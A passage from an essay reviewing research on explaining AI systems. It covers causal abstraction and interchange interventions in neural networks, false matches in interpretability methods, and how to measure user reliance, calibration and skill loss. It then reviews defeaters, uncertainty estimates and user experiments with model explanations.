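How good a simple model is also depends on the distance used to measure its errors. Beckers and colleagues mention that one researcher may give errors about gender no weight, while another cares about gender but not height. The same model can therefore be nearly perfect for one person and useless for another. A user learns little from "approximately faithful" but could use a specific bound, such as "within five percentage points for any change in age or blood pressure."

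There is also more than one way to carry out an intervention on a simple model. Setting a room to 70°F normally means warming it fairly evenly, but one could also superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average is 70°F. Beckers and colleagues suggest weighting each way by its likelihood. Neural networks have the same problem, since many patterns of activation can correspond to one value of a readable variable, and some never occur when the network runs normally.

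The order of the steps also matters. If researchers find an exact abstraction and then round it off, the rounding is the only source of error. If they simplify a slightly inaccurate copy of the network, a small error can grow. For example, an error of 10 can change a score of −5 to 5, which turns a refusal into an approval.

### Swapping activations between inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned constructive abstraction into an experimental method. Researchers write down a simple causal model that might describe a network, look for groups of neurons that might play the role of the model's variables, and test each pairing with interchange interventions. An interchange intervention is activation patching in which researchers first use the simple model to predict what the network should output after the swap.

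Their illustration is a network that adds three digits. According to the hypothesis, it first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. The researchers also run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at the location in question. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that location with the saved activations. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 4 + 5 from the second input to 3 from the first. Other hypotheses predict other results:

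| What the location stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the final total | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

One swap could give 12 by accident. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the swap gives the predicted result for every pair, and the same is true for the location that stores z, the simple model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

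Later studies usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used a stricter measure, the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members, in either direction, gives the predicted result. They applied it to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained tricky combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right on new examples, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%.

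The simple model compares matching phrases in the two sentences, such as their objects, and combines the results. For nearly every variable in this model, Geiger and colleagues found a substantial set of examples from a sample of 1,000 on which the model was an abstraction of the BERT network. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller. The researchers could also locate variables within the BERT network. For instance, it represented the comparison between the two objects in the fourth layer, at the position of an adjective.

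The same study shows why the method needs interventions. Geiger and colleagues also trained probes, which are small models that predict a variable from the activations. The probes could recover the comparison between the objects at nearly every location tested, but swapping activations had the predicted effect at only a few. At the other locations, the information was present but did not play the predicted causal role. Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method, identified much the same locations as the swaps, but its scores showed only how much each location contributed, not what it represented.

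Results like these fit Millière and Buckner's preference for interventions over probes. They think behavioural tests are not enough either, because such tests show what a network can do but not how. Causal abstraction is a framework for connecting a network's parts to a model that people can read. Millière and Buckner call the methods promising but acknowledge that they are limited and incomplete.

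The 2021 study already shows some of the limitations. Searching every possible location was infeasible, so the researchers considered only the likely ones. They also left out every example that the network got wrong. This was reasonable for learning how the network succeeds, but users who want to recognise bad outputs need to know how it fails.

A simple model can also be very accurate yet leave out what users most need to know. Suppose the adviser's AI is a network that stores the customer's score in one place and whether the customer has a box in another, and one customer in a hundred has a box. Researchers propose a simple model that uses only the score, predicting approval if it is above 0 and refusal otherwise. They test the model by swapping the stored score between customers from the bank's records. Its prediction fails only when the swap gives a low score to a customer with a box.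 This happens in less than 1% of cases, so the model is more than 99% accurate even though it leaves out the shortcut.

### Can any algorithm match any network?

In trained networks, each neuron usually contributes to several readable variables, and each variable is spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates before swapping values. With two neurons a and b, for example, the new coordinates could be a + b and a − b. Researchers swap one of these and convert the result back into activations. In a technique called distributed alignment search, software looks for the coordinates that give the highest accuracy. The technique originally considered only rotations, which turn the coordinate axes without bending or stretching them.

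This adds a new choice to the method, namely which kinds of coordinates to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
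- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network does the task correctly.

Intuitively, the coordinates can perform the algorithm's computation themselves. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a flexible enough formula for the coordinates can compute any quantity the algorithm uses, even if the network never does. After a swap, the formula can select activations that lead to the required output.

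Sutter and colleagues also found such coordinates in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested checks the order in which the names appear and picks the person who isn't giving. With flexible, non-linear coordinates, this algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. Untrained models can't complete the sentence, so the match can't explain how they do it. For the two smallest models, the match was less accurate after full training.

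Restricting the coordinates gave more sensible results. For the largest model, accuracy with linear coordinates rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify concluding from this that the linear result is the true one. Their dilemma is that linear coordinates may miss variables the network uses, while flexible ones can find variables it doesn't use, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing how much flexibility to allow.

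The experiments also show that the theorem undermines these analyses less in practice than it seems to. In a smaller network that compares pairs of objects, one of the three algorithms stayed at around 50% accuracy even with flexible coordinates, probably because the coordinates were not flexible enough. The coordinates for the language models stopped working when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new inputs should play a crucial role in such analyses.

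In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and build on the same point. They compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under a loose enough definition, practically any physical object runs any program. They reply that a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much about the network.

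In one of their examples, a circuit gets two pairs of objects and must determine whether both pairs match or both don't. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. One such circuit instead checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. No part of it checks the second pair, but one can reconstruct that check from the two things it does compute, so with suitable coordinates it also implements the obvious algorithm. However, a single intervention in the algorithm, such as "make the first pair match", then requires changing how two parts of the circuit work.

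Geiger and colleagues argue that this is about as much as we could ask for if we only wanted to explain a fixed set of behaviour by one system at one time. But we almost always want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't seen. If a child uses the obvious algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces, we can expect them to solve it with arrows. Coordinates that don't reflect how a network works give us no grounds for this kind of prediction.

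They cite an encouraging result by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear coordinates. Knowing where a language model represents the variables of an algorithm helped predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model was right when it had fitted the new input into its existing algorithm. This is close to what users need, because it gives them a reason to trust some outputs and not others.

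But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear coordinates can produce false matches. They tested the rule that sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule, but swaps could make a model appear to follow it.

A layer with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first, g, is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The second, n, determines the verb, which is "is" if n is negative and "are" if it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1, and g has no influence on it. We can also describe the layer with the coordinates p = g and q = 2g − n, which keep all the information because n = 2p − q. For "The man next to the counter", p = −1 and q = −1. If we copy p = +1 from the sentence about the woman and leave q unchanged,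 converting back gives n = 2 + 1 = 3, and the model continues with "are". The choice of coordinates created this apparent effect of gender on the verb.

The absurd rule wouldn't deceive anybody, but the other case is more worrying because researchers had taken its hypothesis seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that the language model Llama 3.1 8B does the same. Rotations had failed to find the carried one, but Sutter and colleagues found coordinates, only slightly more flexible than rotations, with which swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. When they removed the supposed variable from the model, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it can hardly have depended on that variable. They caution, however, that language models can sometimes compensate for a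 missing part.

These coordinates worked on test examples not used in the search, so generalising to new examples of the same kind is too weak a requirement. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under stricter conditions, pure rotations can produce such false matches.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier demonstrated a related illusion, in which a swap can work by activating a direction that is normally dormant. They considered this unfaithful. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may also overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so overlap alone doesn't prove that a swap is unfaithful. The 2026 paper treats the illusion as a special case of its own problem and offers a way to recognise it. In a genuine case, the direction that separates the inputs lines up with the direction that changes the output, whereas in the two false cases they were at right angles.

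A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence for a readable model. Given these failures, researchers can, with little extra work, repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network and with a nonsensical algorithm. If either search succeeds, success with the proposed algorithm is only weak evidence for it. They can also try the result on new kinds of input and remove the supposed variable to see whether the network gets worse.

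### What a doctor or loan officer would see

A readable model for the adviser might be: "The AI calculates a score from income and savings and separately checks for a safety deposit box. It forecasts approval if the score is above 0 or there is a box." Researchers would test this model by copying values from one customer's run into another's. For example, a customer with an income of 60,000, savings of 10,000 and a free box has a score of −115,000. If researchers copy this score into the refused applicant's run, the forecast remains a refusal, but if they copy the stored information about the box instead, the forecast changes to approval.

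The adviser gains little from the internal evidence here, since she could discover the same rule by typing different values into the form. Internal interventions are more useful when individual inputs mean nothing to people, as with the pixels of a scan. A hypothetical explanation for a doctor is: "The AI reports pneumonia if it detects a shadow in the lower lung or the watermark of the intensive care scanner. In this scan it detected only the watermark." The doctor would then have good reason to disregard the output. The explanation is also abstract in Buijsman's sense, because it covers all the pixel patterns that count as a shadow or a watermark.

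However, somebody would first have to suspect the watermark. Interchange interventions test a hypothesis about a network's variables, and in the studies above researchers supplied the hypotheses. Forming a hypothesis is easier for addition or grammar, where people already know a good algorithm, than for diagnosis, where a network may rely on something no doctor has thought of.

None of the studies described here produced an explanation for a doctor or a loan officer. Their networks compared objects, added numbers or completed sentences, and the results were accuracy scores and diagrams for other researchers. The studies matched networks to small algorithms for single tasks, so none gave a complete account of a large network. Whether users would benefit from such explanations is untested.

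## What competence means and how to measure it

Testing whether an explanation benefits its users requires deciding what counts as a benefit. Buijsman and colleagues write about autonomy, the ability to decide and act on one's own values. Autonomy requires competence, which is specific to a domain, so a radiologist can get worse at reading scans without getting worse at anything else. Some losses of competence hardly matter. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this is a minor loss because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot, and neither is true of AI.

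### Competence during use and over time

Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements within a domain. For the adviser, this means knowing how banks decide and what to look for in an application. She also needs the metacognitive ability to monitor and control her own thinking. People do this partly through feelings of certainty and doubt. A skilled person uses a familiar tool without thinking about it, and starts to examine it when something seems wrong. If an AI gives no sign of failure, the adviser has no reason to start examining it, even if she knows as much about loans as ever.

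Competence can also decline over time. Financial professionals in one study reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do their tasks without AI. Auditors who had mostly worked with audit support systems did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Students who reviewed each other's work gave better feedback with an AI tool, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once researchers removed it. Buijsman and colleagues admit that this last study did not follow the students for long, so the students may never have acquired the skill, rather than lost it.

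They distinguish this loss of skill from "metacognitive deskilling", in which people lose confidence in their own judgement. Their evidence includes doctors who became less confident in their diagnoses after relying on AI. But if the doctors had been overconfident before, they may now judge their abilities more accurately. We can only tell by comparing their confidence with their results.

### Why trust, understanding and accuracy are not enough

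Researchers often ask users whether they trust an AI or find its explanations satisfying. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, separates measures of trust, reliance and appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude, and a user can trust a system too much. Users' ratings of explanations can also differ from how well they perform with them. In a loan-approval experiment by Cau (2025), people found counterfactual explanations less understandable but made more accurate decisions with them.

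Simulatability, a user's ability to predict the AI's output, is closer to competence but not the same. An adviser who knows about the shortcut can predict every forecast correctly, but if she believes that the bank has the same rule, she won't notice any of the errors. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) gives a more extreme example, an algorithm that decides between two answers by flipping a coin. A user can understand it completely and still have no way to tell whether its answer is correct.

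The accuracy of the final decisions can be misleading too. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user decides each case after seeing its output. Compare her results without an explanation, with one that only makes her trust the AI more, and with one that helps her detect errors:

| | No explanation | Trust-raising explanation | Error-revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 80 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
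| Wrong outputs followed, of 20 | 14 | 19 | 8 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 80 | 86 |

The trust-raising explanation makes the user more accurate overall, but she catches fewer errors. She gains seven correct decisions by following more right outputs and loses five by following more wrong ones. She now catches only one error in 20 and gets 80 decisions right, the same number she would get by accepting every output without looking at the case.

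The gain depends on the AI remaining accurate. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls to 60 of 100 cases, while the user still follows the same shares of right and wrong outputs. She would make 66 correct decisions without an explanation, about 61 with the trust-raising one and almost 80 with the error-revealing one. The trust-raising explanation makes her decisions worse whenever the AI's accuracy is below about 74%.

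### Measuring reliance and sensitivity to errors

Appropriate reliance needs at least two numbers:

- reliance on right advice = right outputs followed ÷ all right outputs
- reliance on wrong advice = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs

Without an explanation, the user follows 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. The trust-raising explanation increases these shares to about 99% and 95%. The error-revealing explanation pushes the first up to 92.5% and cuts the second to 40%.

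A single measure of sensitivity to AI errors should not change merely because a user becomes more or less willing to follow the AI. Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") for this purpose:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs overridden) − z(share of right outputs overridden)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A user who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. In the example, d′ is 0.76 without an explanation, 0.60 with the trust-raising explanation and 1.69 with the error-revealing one.

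These figures are very uncertain for a single user, because there are only 20 wrong outputs. If she had caught two errors instead of one with the trust-raising explanation, her d′ would have been 0.96, which is higher than her d′ without an explanation. A study therefore needs many AI errors, many users or both.

The percentages have another weakness, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out. A user may "follow" correct advice simply because she had already reached the same answer. To separate the two, researchers can ask for her answer before she sees the AI's and use two further measures:

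- relative AI reliance = the share of cases in which she switches to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = the share of cases in which she keeps her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose the user's first answers are right on 56 of the 80 cases that the AI gets right and on 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong, and she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. The results in the example then give these figures:

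| | No explanation | Trust-raising explanation | Error-revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 24 (67%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 14 (43%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses both measures, along with the user's accuracy on all the cases where she and the AI initially disagree. This third measure has the same flaw as overall accuracy. In the example, it rises from 58% to 63% with the trust-raising explanation.

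Relative self-reliance also leaves out the six cases in which the user and the AI make the same mistake. A good explanation might help most in these cases. For example, an adviser might assume that people with a safety deposit box are rich. If the explanation shows that the AI also relies on the box, the adviser could realise that neither judgement is based on the customer's savings. Researchers should therefore report the simple percentages as well.

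### Measuring confidence

Metacognitive competence also involves knowing how well one is doing. According to *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people who misjudge their joint performance with an AI may rely on it too much. *Knowing About Knowing* measures this by asking users how many cases they think they got right:

self-assessment = estimated number correct − actual number correct

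A user who gets 80 cases right but believes she got 92 right has a self-assessment of +12. Her degree of miscalibration is the absolute value, 12.

This total cannot show whether she knows which decisions are doubtful. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, distinguish the calibration of an AI's confidence from its sensitivity, and the distinction applies equally to users. If users state their confidence after every decision, researchers can group the decisions by stated confidence and calculate:

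calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average confidence in group k − share correct in group k|

Here nₖ is the number of decisions in group k and N is the total. One measure of sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

A user who is right on 80 of 100 cases and says "80% sure" every time has a calibration error of 0, but her sensitivity is 0.5, no better than chance. Another user who says "99%" for every correct decision and "90%" for every wrong one is badly overconfident about her mistakes, but her sensitivity is perfect, so she would find all of them by rechecking the decisions she rated 90%. Sensitivity matters more to an adviser who has time to check only some forecasts, while calibration matters more if she has to decide whether to leave a case to the AI altogether. Von Zahn, Liebich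 and colleagues (2025) investigate whether explanations affect people's confidence in their own ability and, through it, whether they delegate cases to the AI.

Users must also act on their doubts. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of following a wrong output. In weak automation bias, people don't consult readily available evidence against the output. In strong automation bias, they know of the evidence and follow the output anyway. The paper cites a flight simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

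Both kinds of bias lead users to rely on wrong advice, but they may need different remedies. An explanation can draw attention to evidence that a user has overlooked, but it may do little for someone who has seen the evidence and still considers the AI a better judge. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by recording which information users open before they decide. Measuring how much thought users give that information is more difficult. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, say that no simple method exists and propose a questionnaire, though people may misjudge their own effort.

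### Measuring skill without the AI

To measure competence over time, researchers have to take the AI away. They can test people without it before and after a period of use, and compare the change with that of similar people who worked without it throughout:

effect on skill = (after − before, with AI use) − (after − before, without AI use)

The comparison group is important because people who are still learning normally improve. If new advisers who use an AI go from 60% to 66% correct while colleagues without it go from 60% to 74%, the AI users are eight points worse off than they would have been without the AI, but their scores alone would show only an improvement.

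The test should also include confidence ratings. Schneider (2025) hypothesises in *Human Metacognition in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that AI assistance weakens people's monitoring of their own thinking, even in later decisions that don't involve AI.

A test of competence should also include cases of the kind that the AI gets wrong. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors after the AI was gone. Explanations could reduce this problem or make it worse. An adviser who reads that approval depends on income + 5 × savings learns the bank's actual rule and can use it without the AI. But if she thinks the full explanation of the AI describes the bank, she will also wrongly conclude that a safety deposit box guarantees a loan.

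### Warnings instead of explanations

Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving users defeaters, an idea that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp developed in more detail. A defeater is information that weakens the case for believing an output. Some defeaters give a reason to doubt that the AI is reliable in the present case. Others are independent evidence for a different conclusion. (The term "undercutting" means the reliability kind in the 2022 paper, as it usually does in philosophy, but the independent kind in the 2025 paper.)

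Defeaters only help if users can take them in before they have to decide. Both a reliability warning and independent evidence could have helped when an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The ship's system first identified the plane correctly as civilian, then as a military aircraft, because an operator had not reset the system's range and it picked up a plane standing on a nearby base. A message about the range would have been a reliability warning. The crew also had independent evidence, since a log listed the commercial flight and a screen showed that the plane was climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending. But they missed the flight in the log, partly because they confused the area's four time zones, and the screen was too far away.

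Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also give formal definitions. The support that an output gives to a claim is:

log [ probability of the output if the claim is true ÷ probability of the output if the claim is false ]

A reliability warning reduces this number. The AI's forecasts were always right on the bank's old records, so a forecast of approval was as strong as evidence can be. But the AI always forecasts approval for customers with a free box, so both probabilities are 1, and the logarithm of 1 ÷ 1 is 0. Once the adviser learns that a customer got the box for free, the forecast gives her no support. Independent evidence, such as a letter in which the bank refuses the customer, instead makes the claim less probable even without the AI's output.

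To find useful defeaters, designers can go through the reasons an AI might be wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp list five: general inaccuracy, differences between the training data and current cases, missing inputs, bias, and correlations that don't reflect causes. A warning that an input is unlike the training data would flag the first customers with a free box and small savings, without anyone having to explain the AI. It would also flag a high earner who has just spent her savings, although the AI forecasts her result correctly, and the adviser couldn't tell from the warning which customer to worry about.

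Correlations that don't reflect causes are the hardest to design for, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp know of no ready tool for detecting them. A causal explanation of the AI could help most here. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp count some explanations as defeaters, such as a saliency map showing that a classifier answered "cat" because of the grass. They also discuss a Dutch tax agency algorithm that wrongly marked many people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. Officials saw only whether the algorithm had marked an application as suspicious. A counterfactual explanation showing that a different nationality would have changed the result could have alerted them.

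Each defeater takes time to consider, and Jovchevski and colleagues warn that users who see too many may start to ignore them. They also suggest "reflection machines", which ask users questions, for instance about alternative interpretations, instead of giving them more information. Buijsman and colleagues, who favor defeaters, concede that evidence for their benefits is still lacking, much as it is for causal explanations.

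### Uncertainty estimates

In a published reply to *Autonomy by Design*, Sass (2025) argued for telling users how uncertain each output is. *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) summarises the proposal as combining uncertainty estimates with explanations and professional training, so that users know when an output needs closer attention. Sass also wanted researchers to evaluate these methods in each domain.

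Buijsman and colleagues accept that such estimates can help but object that Sass leaves too much to users. Even if the estimates are accurate and warnings are rare, people may stop paying attention when they have little to do except wait for one. Drivers of partly automated cars react more slowly for this reason. Buijsman and colleagues call it an open question whether users would respond to uncertainty warnings in the same way. An employer may also reward quick decisions and penalise staff who stop to check.

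They suggest using uncertainty as a filter instead, so that the AI decides the clear cases and people decide the others. In the 100-case example, suppose the AI marks 30 cases as uncertain and these contain 15 of its 20 errors. It gets 65 of the other 70 right. If the user decides the 30 uncertain cases alone and gets 70% of them right, she adds 21 correct decisions, for a total of 86, the same as with the error-revealing explanation. But if the uncertainty estimates were unrelated to the errors, the 30 cases would contain only six of them, and the total would be 77, fewer than the 80 the AI gets right by itself. The filter also leaves nobody to catch errors in the cases that the AI decides.

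An AI can also be confidently wrong. Since the shortcut never failed in training, the adviser's AI may report low uncertainty for customers with a free box. Sass suggests using an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. The models would disagree about these customers if only some had learned the shortcut, and the adviser would see that the forecast was doubtful. But if all the models had learned it, they would agree on the wrong answer.

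Another objection is that some uncertainty can't be expressed as a number. Flynn (2026), in *Beyond Quantification*, interviews Sylvie Delacroix, who argues that AI for professionals should help experts express and work through such uncertainty together.

### Giving the AI a different role

In his 2026 paper on accuracy, Buijsman responds to philosophers who think a sufficiently accurate AI doesn't need explanations. He argues that even if only outcomes matter, the relevant accuracy is that of the final decision, which often depends on a person as well as the AI. The user in the example gets only 78 cases right with an AI that gets 80 right. People also need to know the reasoning behind a decision in order to contest it or prevent the same mistake in future.

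He does not conclude that opaque AI should be banned from important decisions. Instead, he recommends avoiding systems whose output is nearly the same thing as the decision a person has to make. He gives three examples of better roles:

- An AI for suspected sepsis proposes hypotheses and further tests. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they can explain without mentioning the AI.
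- In a breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and one AI examined the images independently, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious.
- At a health insurer, an AI approves straightforward claims. Employees assess all the others without its help.

Each arrangement depends on its setting. Doctors must still be able to judge which tests are necessary, and independent screening works only if follow-up tests can identify the false alarms. The insurer can automate approvals because customers have no reason to contest them.

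The adviser could make her own forecast before seeing the AI's and investigate when the two differ. Under the earlier assumptions about their first answers, she and the AI would disagree on 38 of the 100 cases. If her investigations always found the right answer, she would get 94 cases right, missing only the six that both had got wrong. She would also keep practising her skill, though she would save less time.

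Some work is hard to divide in this way. A language model that helps write software usually has to work on the same code as the programmer. For such tasks, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, as pilots and doctors already do for other skills. They know of no evidence on whether practice also helps people recognise an AI's failures.

### Does competence require explanations?

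Competence doesn't always require an explanation of the AI. The radiologist who pauses an MRI scan doesn't need to know how the machine computes the image. An independent second opinion or a warning about an unusual input may be enough to catch an AI's error. The coin-flipping algorithm shows that an explanation may not be enough if the user has no other information about the right answer.

Explanations are more useful when circumstances change in a way that nobody designed a warning for. Suppose the bank announces that it will now multiply savings by 4 instead of 5. New applicants look like the old ones, so no warning about unusual inputs will appear, and the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty won't change. For a customer with an income of 60,000, savings of 40,000 and no box, the AI still calculates a score of +35,000 and forecasts approval, but the score under the new rule is −5,000,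 so the bank will refuse. An adviser who knows that the AI multiplies savings by 5 can work out which forecasts to reject before seeing any fail.

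## What experiments with users have found

An adviser who knows the AI's rule could work out which forecasts to reject, but real users may not do this. Buijsman and colleagues claim that popular explanation techniques bring users little or no cognitive benefit, don't lead them to accept right outputs or reject wrong ones more often, and don't make them better at anticipating what the AI will do with a new input. They cite one study for each of these three claims, but only one of the studies supports its claim, and it tested rules and examples, not feature attributions.

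### A model that users could see through

For the claim about anticipating outputs, Buijsman and colleagues cite a series of four experiments with 3,800 people. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that some users did anticipate outputs better. (Buijsman and colleagues cite the conference version, from 2021.)

The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results. The first experiment split 1,250 people into five groups, one of which had no model. For the other four groups, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its multipliers were either shown or hidden. All four versions gave the same rounded predictions, except for one unusual apartment. After ten practice apartments,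 participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-feature model were the most accurate at guessing its predictions, and people who could see the eight-feature model were the least accurate. So users can learn to anticipate a model's predictions if its rule is short enough.

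On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better to accept the model's predictions than to adjust them. But those who could see the two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than those with the hidden eight-feature model did to theirs. They reported being slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

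The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was too high. Participants who could see the amount added per bathroom stayed closer to this prediction than participants who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth gave the same result.

I think this is more damaging to causal explanations than to the popular techniques, which the experiments didn't test. A linear model with visible numbers is a complete and exact rule for how the output depends on the inputs, so it gives the correct output for any change to an input. By the standards of Buijsman's account, at least the two-feature version is about as good as an explanation can be. The account implies that such a rule should help people predict the output, and it did. But the participants did not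 notice when the rule gave a silly answer. They could see the $350,000 figure and that the apartment had only one bedroom, but they still had to connect the two facts.

The other two experiments suggest why this was hard. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they encountered the model. Those who could see its numbers then corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people read a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the numbers almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the odd combination of rooms.

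The extra message is the kind of defeater that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend. It helped people who could see the model catch up with the others, but not do better than them, so this experiment gives no sign that a rule plus a warning works better than a warning alone. An adviser who has read that her AI counts safety deposit boxes may similarly need a reminder when a customer has a free box.

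### Heatmaps for pictures

The claim about accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones has weaker support. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) showed 139 people 24 pictures each. Each picture came with its correct label and one explanation of an image classifier's output, but not the output itself. Participants had to say whether the classifier had labelled the picture correctly, which it had in half the cases.

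Five of the six explanation methods produced heatmaps: SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The sixth listed the classifier's confidence in its top three answers. In the table, d′ (sensitivity to errors) is calculated from the two averages before it.

| Explanation | Right outputs judged right | Wrong outputs judged wrong | d′ | All judgements correct |
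|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75% | 64% | 1.05 | 70% |
| Grad-CAM | 78% | 42% | 0.59 | 60% |
| LRP | 75% | 42% | 0.46 | 58% |
| SHAP | 34% | 78% | 0.35 | 56% |
| LIME | 59% | 50% | 0.23 | 55% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 0.16 | 53% |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP helped people most to question the AI's decisions, but it did so only by making them suspicious of right and wrong outputs alike. They rejected 78% of the wrong outputs, but also two thirds of the right ones. Grad-CAM had the opposite effect, and people who saw its heatmaps approved more than half of the wrong outputs.

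With each of the six methods, participants did better than the 50% expected from guessing. But they all saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether these explanations improve decisions, although Buijsman and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations don't. People who know the correct label can often tell that a picture is hard to recognise, so participants might have beaten 50% without any heatmap. Real users also face the reverse task, since they see the AI's answer and don't know the correct one. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is somewhat staged.

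The confidence scores are the surprise. Despite Buijsman and colleagues' doubts about such ratings, they were more useful on ordinary pictures than any heatmap.

### Rules, examples and more recent results

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. Users were given contrastive rules, contrastive examples or no explanation. According to the summary in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), neither kind of explanation helped people predict what the system would advise, and people tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong. The rules did help users identify the feature that had decided a case, and gave them a stronger feeling of understanding.

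"Little or no benefit" describes this fairly. But Buijsman recommends something close to a rule with a contrast, not feature attribution, so the best evidence against current techniques counts at least as much against one of the proposed replacements.

Later results are more mixed. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang had 4,302 people online classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance. This is encouraging, but an explanation can have the same effect merely by making people trust an accurate AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, by von Zahn and colleagues, reviews earlier work before presenting its own experiments, citing one study in which explanations improved performance, one in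 which they made hardly any difference and one in which they made performance worse.

### Do people read attributions as causal?

A chart that gives income a score of −15,000 doesn't show what would happen if income rose, but people may read it that way. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which Tim Miller concluded that people prefer causal explanations and tend to ask what the output would have been if a feature had been different. Someone asking that question could easily mistake an attribution score for the answer.

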